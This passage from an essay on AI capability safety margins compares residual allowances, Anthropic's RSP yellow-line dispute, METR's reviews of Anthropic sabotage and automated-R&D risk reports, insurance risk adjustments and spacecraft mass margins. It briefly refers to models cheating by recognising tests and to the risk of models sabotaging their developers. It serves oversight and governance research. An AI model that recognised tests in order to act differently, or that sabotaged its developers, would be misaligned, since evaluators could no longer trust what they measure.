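Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett developed this idea in work for NASA on margins for unknown and underappreciated risks. Analysts of a new spacecraft add up the dangers they know of to estimate the probability of losing it. The true probability is usually higher, because they have missed some dangers and underestimated others. If there are records for earlier systems, the analysts can compare the initial estimates with what happened later, and use the gap to decide how much to add to the new estimate.

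The result depends on whose estimate goes into the comparison. The shuttle flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. NASA analysts later reassessed the early flights with the knowledge gained over the whole programme, and put the risk on the first of them at roughly 1 in 10. Here is how the estimates from the time of the Challenger inquiry compare:

| Estimate | Against the whole record, 1 in 68 | Against the first flights, roughly 1 in 10 |
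|---|---|---|
| Managers, 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 times too low | 10,000 times too low |
| Engineers, 1 in 100 | 1.5 times too low | 10 times too low |

A residual factor taken from the managers' record would therefore be useless to the engineers, and vice versa. A developer needs to take its factor from its own past estimates, or from those of people who work the same way. The table also shows that a new system can be much more dangerous than its long-run record suggests, because its operators have not yet found and fixed the early faults. An average over many years would give too small a factor for the first flights.

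These are ratios of probabilities, so an AI developer cannot apply them to a score measured in hours. It can make the same comparison on its own scale:

*residual allowance = capability found later / (score × named allowances)*

Suppose last year's model scored 2 hours, and the four named allowances, which multiply to 7.8, gave an upper figure of 15.6 hours. By the next assessment, the best result anyone had obtained with that model was 20 hours. Last year's list should therefore have had a residual allowance of at least 20 / 15.6, or 1.28. The right allowance could be larger, because even the best result so far may fall short of what the model can do.

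One model is not enough to set the figure. If the developer collects such ratios for several models and uses the largest, the chance that the next model exceeds it is

*1 / (number of past models + 1),*

provided that the next model is no more likely to spring a surprise than the earlier ones were. Five past models leave a 1 in 6 chance that the allowance is too small. To get the chance down to 1 in 20, the developer needs 19.

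Few developers could assemble 19 useful pairs, because without full lists of sized allowances they have hardly any past totals to compare with later findings. A developer could calculate the total its list would have given for older models, but only with hindsight, and Fischhoff warns that people who know how things turned out exaggerate what they could have foreseen. Successive models from one company also share methods and testers, so ten of them may provide much less information than ten separate cases.

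The condition about the next model is even harder to meet, as the example of test recognition shows. Fischhoff points out that, for nuclear reactors, fixing the faults that past surprises revealed also makes the old record a poorer guide. If a developer has learned to catch one kind of cheating, the ratio from a year when it missed that cheating may now be too high, but the next surprise may be larger than any so far.

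For now, a residual allowance in AI will be mostly a judgment, informed by a few ratios. Yet in the worked example, a fifth allowance of 1.3 reversed the decision, so the number with the least evidence behind it can determine whether a developer releases a model. It is also the easiest to negotiate away, because its defenders cannot name what it is for. A developer could at least start recording the pairs that might eventually yield a better figure.

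## Can outsiders check and compare the margins?

Records of past estimates help the developer that keeps them, but they help outsiders only if outsiders can read them. Some outsiders only want to see how a developer reached its decision. Others want to check the reasoning against evidence, and regulators or customers may want to know which of two developers is more cautious.

An overall margin can be enough for outsiders who only want to see the reasoning, because the developer can explain in a page of prose why one missing skill matters more than nine strong ones. An itemised entry such as "elicitation: 1.5" explains little until the developer adds its basis. However, a list shows how much weight the developer gives each source of error, which prose often leaves vague.

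Loose wording can also hide what a developer has promised. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which said the company would routinely check whether six months had passed since its last full assessment. If staff checked every two months, he pointed out, they might look after five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not look again until seven and a half. He did not doubt that Anthropic meant six months at most, but he complained that such wording made it hard to state what the company had committed to, and so to compare its commitments with those of others.

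### The yellow line

Stein-Perlman had a more serious dispute with Anthropic over whether a test score was the dangerous level itself or a warning set below it. The dispute was about the 2023 policy's tests for autonomous capabilities, in which a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

Anthropic described the 50% mark in two ways. In the main text, it defined the next safety level by a 50% success rate on the tasks in the appendix, which made 50% look like the threshold. But in the appendix, it wrote that it had chosen a conservative 50% to implement its safety buffer, which suggested an alarm level set below the threshold.

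When Anthropic published its test results for Claude 3 Opus in May 2024, it called the 50% mark a "yellow line". Stein-Perlman read this as a quiet retreat from treating 50% as the threshold at which a model needed stronger safeguards. If the mark was only a warning, he thought, Anthropic could let a model pass it and then argue that the model was still safe. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* he wrote that he would have called the company's account a lie, except that the people he spoke to there genuinely seemed not to understand the problem. Claude 3 Opus had not reached 50%, so no decision depended on whether the mark was a threshold or a warning.

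Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the difference was only in terminology. Staff used "yellow line" for the score above which they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and "red line" for the level at which the capability would definitely be present. The yellow line should be lower, and crossing it should trigger the next safety level. Stein-Perlman answered that he could find nothing in the policy that let the company use its judgment in this way.

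Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then went through the text and largely sided with Hubinger. He concluded that Anthropic had defined the red line by a whole class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours and were simpler precursors of a model copying itself. The yellow line referred only to the five sample tasks, which Anthropic had always expected to change. On this reading, the company had not clearly changed its policy. But Greenblatt also noted that if the five tasks were a fair sample of the class, 50% on the sample was not clearly below 50% on the class. Either the yellow line was a poor warning, or Anthropic had come to think the five tasks were unusually easy and had not said so. He wondered whether the one-in-ten rule was meant to provide the missing margin.

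A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on reading the rule correctly. Suppose all the tasks are equally hard for a model. It will pass half of them, on average, if it succeeds in about 6.7% of its individual tries, because

*1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.*

If the red line meant succeeding in half of all tries, the yellow line was less than a seventh of that rate. If the one-in-ten rule also applied to the red line, there was no gap between the two lines.

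Stein-Perlman accepted Greenblatt's reading and corrected the claim wherever he had made it in public. He still thought the policy ambiguous, but no longer believed it had contained the commitment he had accused Anthropic of ignoring. Anthropic also acknowledged a narrower ambiguity. It had replaced the five placeholder tasks with new ones, and a reader could take the old policy to require a formal amendment for that.

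Anthropic had stated its buffer only as 6x in effective compute, which nobody could convert into a share of tasks passed. The company could have prevented the argument by stating both the alarm level and the danger level as test scores. For example, it might have written that a model is dangerous when it passes 80% of these tasks (an invented figure), that the alarm sounds at 50%, and that going from 50% to 80% should take six times the effective compute. Outsiders would still not have known whether the 6x was right, but they would have known which score required which response. An overall margin stated this way would have prevented the argument just as well as an itemised one.

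### What reviewers could verify

To check a margin against evidence, an outsider needs access to the developer's records or to the model. METR has had unusually good access. When METR (2025) reviewed an early Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR judged the redactions justified on balance. METR was examining Anthropic's case, which is a smaller task than building an independent one.

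In March 2026, METR again read an unredacted report, this time on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, although more analysis could have improved some parts. METR (2026) published its reviews of both the February and March versions of the report and explained how the reviews differed.

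The next review was less favourable. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) read the report and non-public material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR kept that conclusion in the updated version of its review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

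This shows that outsiders with good access can check an overall judgment and reject the argument for it without a list of allowances. Rejecting the argument does not establish that the risk was high. Without a list, outsiders also cannot easily tell the public how far short the argument fell. With a published one, METR could have done so by proposing a different value for one allowance.

Anthropic also largely controls when a full review must happen. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a Risk Report needs one only if two conditions hold:

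- it covers a model that the company has concluded is past the threshold for automated research;
- the company or its Trust judges the public version so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. But the policy does not require an outside check when a model is close to the threshold and the company says the model has not crossed it, which is when a margin matters most. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his commentary on the August report, that the Trust had not requested a review. He thought it should at least do so next time.

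When a full review takes place, the terms are generous. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, and whether any redacted passage is material to a disagreement. Under these terms, they are not asked to estimate the margin, though they could.

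Reviewers may criticise the company freely but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. This rule would limit what they could publish about an itemised margin. An allowance for growth in effective compute depends on how much computation the developer uses in training, and competitors could infer cost and perhaps size from that. Reviewers might be able to confirm that an allowance of 2 is sound but not publish the supporting figures, so the public would have to trust the reviewers.

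About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The review does not cover outcomes. The policy no longer sets a buffer, so the reviewer has no margin to check.

Outside scrutiny also varies by type of risk. Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed any independent assessment of the non-public evidence behind its chemical and biological weapons verdict on Mythos 5.1. It then assessed Opus 5.5 by comparing it with that model.

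### Why two lists may not compare

An outside team that examines several developers provides a better basis for comparison than the developers' own accounts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations. METR had no established template, and it studied the risks from models that companies use internally rather than the size of their safety margins.

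Such a team may still be needed when developers publish their lists, because comparing the lists line by line can fail. Suppose three developers test the same model, and an existing tool lets it complete tasks that are 40% longer. Developer A tests without the tool and counts its effect under elicitation, because the testers could have used it. Developer B also tests without it but counts the effect under enhancement, because customers will add the tool after release. Developer C gives the model the tool during the test.

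| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 hours | 4 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Elicitation | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Post-release enhancement | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Growth between assessments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Measurement error | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Combined factor | 10.9 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Result | 43.7 hours | 43.7 hours | 43.7 hours |

All three developers believe the same things about the model, and none of them clears it against a threshold of 40 hours. Yet A looks the most careful about elicitation, B looks the most careful about enhancement, and C appears to have the smallest margin. Outsiders can't compare even the combined factors unless the developers tested under the same conditions.

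Developers could solve part of this problem with a shared rule, such as counting anything available on the day of the test under elicitation. They would also have to publish which tools and how much time they gave the model. Overall margins have the same problem, since a factor of 10 is more cautious if the model had the tool during the test than if it did not. With an itemised margin, a reader can at least ask each developer where it counted the tool.

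Margins are also hard to compare when they use different units. Anthropic's old buffer was in effective compute, while the example above is in hours of human work. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic once estimated, effective compute increases sixfold in about six months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete also doubled every six months, a sixfold buffer in effective compute and a twofold buffer in hours would be the same margin. A reader who compared only the numbers would think one developer three times as cautious as the other. The conversion assumes that both trends hold for the dangerous skill in question, which may not be true.

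A common format would not by itself hold back a developer who doubts that the danger is real. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman applies the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher who is sceptical of the danger. The test is whether a policy would still be sufficient if a developer that did not take the risk seriously adopted it. He thought Anthropic's safeguards for the next safety level failed, because the company had left most of the detail to later argument. A blank list of allowances would also fail, because a sceptic could enter 1.05 on every line, give a reason for each, and have a complete itemised margin of about 1.2.

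One participant in the discussion under the post came to favour flexible commitments, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will turn out best, but added that strong versions require outside audits. Allowances require them too, because if only the developer can reject a figure, the list mainly shows how cautious the developer wants to be.

### Scoring what developers have written

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI's researchers tried to rank twelve developers by scoring their published rules against 65 weighted criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

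The researchers cover safety margins under risk analysis and evaluation, where they say that thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The median company score in this area was 17%, and even a combination of the best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, readers have no standard for deciding whether a margin is large enough, even if they know its size.

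The criteria probably reward stated numbers over sound ones to some extent. The researchers list two relevant limitations: they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and written commitments may not match what a company does. A developer that published a poorly supported allowance of 2 could therefore outscore one that had a better-supported margin but didn't publish it. However, the researchers also accept qualitative conditions if they are measurable, and want companies to base their thresholds on a model of how the harm could happen. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see why they gave it.

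Their ranking is an itemised total, with the usual weaknesses. Two companies can reach the same score with quite different strengths, and other weights could change the order. The ranking also dates quickly, since Anthropic replaced the rules behind its 34% two months later. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They warn that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company keeps no log of its changes.

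Penalties for breaking a published safety framework could discourage developers from stating a margin. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own, although the researchers note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promised factor of 6 is much easier to violate than a promise of "adequate" room. Anthropic admitted its problem with the 6x buffer before the law existed, but a company in the same position today might prefer not to have published the figure. Requiring every developer to state the size of its margin would remove the advantage of staying vague.

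### How insurers state theirs

Insurers have already been through a similar change. Many used to build caution into the assumptions behind their reserves for future claims, for example by assuming that claims would cost more than the insurer expected. An outsider could not tell whether a reserve was large because the insurer expected many claims or because it was being careful.

IFRS 17, an international accounting standard that took effect in January 2023, requires insurers to separate their estimate from their safety margin. They first estimate the average of the possible future payments, with no caution added. They then add a "risk adjustment" for uncertainty about such things as the number, size and timing of claims, and they may not count the same caution in both places. They must also disclose the confidence level that the adjustment corresponds to, even if they used another method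 to set it. At a level of 75%, for instance, an insurer expects its reserve to be enough in three cases out of four.

This makes insurers easier to compare than hidden margins did, but not fully comparable. The standard lets each insurer choose its method and how much credit to take for spreading its risks. It also does not set the period that the confidence level covers, so some insurers consider what could go wrong over one year and others over the whole life of their contracts.

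Suppose an insurer adds a reserve of £100 million. If its payments follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of £80 million on the one-year view and £160 million on the lifetime view, that reserve has a confidence level of 89% on the first view and 73% on the second. Two insurers that report the same level may therefore not be equally cautious. The text of the standard cannot show how much better investors now compare insurers in practice.

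The insurers' margin is explicit but not itemised, since the standard doesn't require them to split the adjustment by source of uncertainty. An AI developer could likewise state a confidence level for either kind of margin. In the earlier example, there was a 50% chance that the true combined factor was no higher than 7.8, and a 95% chance that it was no higher than about 30. Two developers who published those totals might hold identical beliefs about the model and differ only in how sure they wanted to be. Readers could see this from stated confidence levels, but not from a list of allowances alone. However, insurers can base their confidence levels on long records of claims, and auditors examine their accounts, whereas an AI developer's claim of 95% confidence would for now be a matter of judgment.

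### Who can see the margins now

The European AI Office has the clearest right to see a developer's margin, because it receives the Model Reports of companies that sign the EU code. Since August 2026 the European Commission, of which the office is part, has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

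A developer that has not signed the code can try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. For developers that have signed, the office can examine several companies' justifications side by side, which readers of public documents cannot do. If one company counted a tool under elicitation and another under enhancement, officials could ask both to restate their figures on the same basis. They could also ask for the size of a margin that a company had described only in words. They may well need to do both before they can compare the margins.

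No request, finding or audit rule about a safety margin seems to have become public by December 2026. The office has to protect companies' confidential information, so it could have asked about margins without the public knowing. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. If officials decided that a company's margin was too small, the public might not find out unless the Commission announced it.

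## Arrangements that combine a list with a judgment

A regulator that wants to inspect a developer's margin could ask for both a list of allowances, each with a size, and an overall judgment. Spacecraft engineers already manage mass in roughly this way. A rule could also set a minimum for the list's total, or have people size each allowance before judging the margin as a whole. Nobody seems to have proposed any of these arrangements for AI capability margins, so they are only suggestions here.

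### Spare mass that component teams cannot spend

A rocket can lift only a limited weight, and spacecraft tend to get heavier during design. *Resource Management and Contingencies in Aerospace Concurrent Engineering* points out that these gains compound, because added weight in one subsystem leads to added weight in another. For example, a heavier instrument may need a stronger frame.

Engineers therefore leave room under the mass limit and, following standard S-120A of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, divide it into growth allowances and a mass margin. They start from the basic mass, the current estimate for the hardware without fuel. To each component they add a growth allowance, which is larger for less mature designs. For small satellites, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2016) sets this allowance at 20% for newly developed equipment. The basic mass plus all the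 allowances is the predicted mass, and the difference between that and the limit is the mass margin.

Under NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), the engineer responsible for a component sets its growth allowance, and managers may not assign it from the top down. The project holds a single margin for the whole mission to cover "unknown unknowns", because a pooled margin can be smaller than the total of separate margins for every subsystem. A team that expects to exceed its allocation must tell the project and start working on the problem. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), another NASA centre, higher management can also hold back a reserve for changes in the mission's scope and other surprises.

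The required margin, shown in the table as a percentage of basic mass, falls as the design matures. The last column gives the margin a project needs to exceed for a "green" grade in the US Air Force Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018). The first and fourth rows group milestones that are similar but not identical.

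| Milestone | Goddard: margin | JPL: margin | Air Force: allowance + margin = total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mission or requirements review | Over 15% | 23% | 15% + 15% = 30% |
| Preliminary design review | Over 10% | 12% | 12% + 9% = 21% |
| Critical design review | Over 5% | 5% | 7% + 5% = 12% |
| Design release or system integration | Over 2% | 2% | 3% + 2% = 5% |
| Launch or final mass | 0% | 0% | 0% + 1% = 1% |

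Suppose a spacecraft has a basic mass of 1,000 kg, allowances of 150 kg and a limit of 1,320 kg. Its margin is 170 kg, or 17% of the basic mass, which is enough for Goddard's early review but not for JPL's. By the preliminary design review, the basic mass has grown to 1,090 kg, and the allowances have shrunk to 110 kg because the designs are more mature. The project has used 50 kg of its margin, leaving 120 kg, or 11%, which still meets Goddard's requirement but not JPL's.

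A Goddard project that departs from the rules has to give its reasons and report the added risk at major reviews. JPL says its limits reflect past experience and are not guarantees. They are meant to start a discussion when a project believes that past experience doesn't apply to it, for example because it is building a copy of an earlier design. Such beliefs deserve some suspicion, because engineers often modify units they had planned to reuse unchanged, and most of the modified units get heavier.

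An AI developer could divide control in the same way. Testers would set the elicitation allowance, the training team would set the allowance for growth, and someone with no stake in the release would control an additional factor that neither team could use. In the invented example, the threshold is 10 times the score and the four allowances account for a factor of 7.8, leaving 10 / 7.8 = 1.28. A developer that required a further factor of 1.3 would therefore not clear the model. This additional factor is the same as the residual allowance of 1.3, except that someone is responsible for defending it.

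A separate pool of margin leaves room for what is not on the list, but it does less to prevent bargaining. If the testers cut the elicitation allowance from 1.5 to 1.28, the factor left over rises from 1.28 to about 1.5, and the model passes. Spacecraft teams could do the same, because every kilogram they take off an allowance becomes a kilogram of margin. But the standard ties their allowances to the maturity of the design and to records of past growth, so engineers have less freedom to choose a convenient figure.

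AI developers lack those records. They are incomplete even in spaceflight, and NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommended that the agency maintain and expand a database of mass growth. The team had begun one with the basic, predicted and allowable masses of projects such as Apollo and the Juno probe, recorded every month or quarter where available. An AI developer could similarly record the score, the adjusted score and the threshold at every assessment. However, nobody can measure a model's full capability as directly as engineers can weigh a finished spacecraft.

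The timing also differs. A spacecraft's margin can fall to zero by launch because its hardware has stopped changing. Users begin to enhance an AI model when it is released, so a developer that copied the falling percentages would have no margin left at that point.

### A floor under the total

The Air Force table also grades the sum of allowance and margin. At the preliminary design review, a total above 21% of basic mass is green and one of 13% or less is red. The total depends only on the basic mass and the limit, so a team can't improve it by trimming an allowance. The most critical programmes must set up a control board if their margins are unacceptable or have not been assessed. The percentages are recommendations, so a low total brings scrutiny but does not automatically stop the project.

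A stricter rule for AI would let a developer revise any allowance based on evidence but would keep the combined factor at or above a fixed minimum. In the earlier bargaining example, four cuts of 15% lowered the factor from 7.8 to 4.1, so a model that had scored 9 hours passed. With a minimum of 8, its adjusted score would be 72 hours, above the 40-hour threshold.

The same floor would not stop the original model, because its 4 hours would become 32 and the developer would still clear it. The residual allowance of 1.3 does stop it, by raising the factor to about 10.1 and the result to about 40.6 hours. But people who want the release can argue for removing the allowance, so a developer may want both the allowance and the floor. It would then apply the larger of its list's total and the floor. Otherwise, a manager could cut an honest total of 12 to 8 and say the rule allows it.

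A floor also blocks justified reductions. If a developer removed measurement error by running many more tasks and tested twice as often, its combined factor could fall to about 4.2, but under a floor of 8 it would get no credit for this work. One remedy is to set lower floors for developers that test more often, much as the spacecraft percentages fall at later milestones.

Exceptions can also create problems. The Air Force recommends smaller margins when unchanged designs make up more than half of a spacecraft's mass. At the preliminary design review, such a spacecraft needs a margin above 5%, instead of 9%, for a green grade. An AI developer with a similar exception could be tempted to call a new model a minor update. It could also leave the factor unchanged and choose a more favourable way of scoring the test, so the rule would have to specify the scoring method as well.

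It is harder to decide who should set the floor and on what basis. A developer can remove its own floor, as Anthropic did when it dropped its sixfold buffer, which had worked somewhat like one. A regulator would have less reason to lower a floor to allow a launch. Measure 4.1 of the EU code requires an appropriate margin but sets no minimum, so a numerical floor would be a new requirement.

The floor could be based on the ratio between what people later got models to do and what the original tests showed. In the earlier invented case, last year's model scored 2 hours and later managed 20, a ratio of 10, so a floor of 8 would be too low for models like it. One case is far too little evidence for a general rule. Space agencies also use round figures. ESA's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) applies a 20% system-level margin to a spacecraft's dry mass. JPL can at least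 say that its limits are representative of past projects, but a first floor for AI would be mostly a judgment about how much error is tolerable, and whoever set it should say so.

### Parts first, judgment last

The mediating assessments protocol leaves the final decision to a panel but controls the order in which the panel forms its opinion. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, designed it for choices such as whether to buy a company. It works as follows:

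1. Before looking at the case, the decision-makers choose a handful of questions that matter most.
2. People rate the evidence on each question separately, without being influenced by each other or by the answers to the other questions.
3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the ratings are finished, unless someone discovers a fact that settles the matter.
4. The panel looks at all the ratings together, discusses the whole case and votes.

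The order is meant to counter the habit of forming an early impression and then reading later evidence as confirming it. Kahneman and colleagues prefer numerical ratings because a word like "strong" can mean different things to people who already have different impressions. For repeated decisions, they suggest comparing each case with named earlier cases. They advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because the factors may interact. However, a panel should first rate any question that could settle the decision on its own.

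The idea came from job interviews. In 1956 Kahneman, then in the Israeli Army, found that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their success poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately instead, such as sociability and punctuality. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the scores gave the best prediction.

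There is much less evidence on the protocol itself. A venture capital firm that adopted it told Kahneman and colleagues that the protocol saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. They concede that quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

Other hiring research casts doubt on the last step. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 17 studies that compared experts' overall judgments with formulas using much the same information. A correlation of 1 in this table would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none:

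| What they predicted | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Under the strictest correction for chance, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but judgment never outperformed the formula. In many of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well but combine it less well, partly because they weigh the same facts differently from case to case. When there are too few past cases to calculate weights, they suggest having experts choose the weights and then using a formula to apply them consistently. This supports letting experts choose the size of each allowance and then multiplying the allowances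 together.

In *The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022), 269 people with hiring experience predicted applicants' performance from two test scores and an interview rating. Unaided judgment had an average correlation of 0.16 with actual performance. The correlation was 0.28 when people adjusted a formula's prediction, 0.31 when they chose the formula's weights themselves, and 0.36 when the prescribed formula was used alone. So a panel that sees the itemised scores first may well do better than one that doesn't, but it may still make the formula's answer worse. There is still a practical reason to allow adjustments. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* reports earlier research which found that decision-makers are more likely to use a formula if they keep some control over the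 decision.

That evidence comes from decisions about job applicants and students, where researchers could later check the predictions. A capability panel also has a different task, because it must guard against a rare and serious error. I would therefore keep the final judgment but limit it, perhaps by letting the panel raise the combined factor but never lower it. If the panel thought an allowance was too large, it would have to return the allowance to the people who set it, with new evidence.

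In the invented example, four teams would separately submit 1.5, 2, 2 and 1.3. The panel would see the product, 7.8, and only then give its own factor, say 10. With the one-way rule, the developer uses 10 and does not clear the model. If it instead averaged the two factors on a logarithmic scale, it would get

*√(7.8 × 10) ≈ 8.8,*

which gives 35 hours and clears the model. The developer therefore has to choose the method of combining them before anyone sees the result.

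Having separate teams estimate the allowances could also make their errors less correlated. If the correlation in the earlier calculation fell from 0.5 to 0, the uncertainty of the total would fall from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.3. The real gain would probably be smaller, because teams in one company share data and assumptions. The protocol also does little to prevent omissions, because the panel chooses its questions in advance and may leave one out.

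### Fixing the total before the parts

A panel could work in the opposite order, choosing an overall factor of 10 and then dividing it among the allowances. This prevents people from inflating the total by adding rows or by being cautious on every line. But because the allowances are derived from the total, they no longer provide an independent check on it. If research showed that one allowance was too small, the panel could keep the total at 10 by quietly reducing another.

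The American steel code started from a total, but it had decades of standing buildings to support it. Spacecraft engineers work in both directions. The mass limit is set from above, component engineers supply the growth allowances, and the margin is what remains between them. An AI developer can likewise set the threshold from above and have testers estimate the allowances from below.

Among AI documents, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closest to the mediating assessments protocol, because it grades many separate claims in words and also gives an overall verdict. The protocol would also require people to grade those claims independently before anyone discussed the verdict. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a partial counterpart to the spacecraft pool, since a factor of 1.5 remained in its margin after worst-case growth between tests. But that remainder also had to cover known problems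 such as poor elicitation, and the policy put nobody in charge of allocating it.
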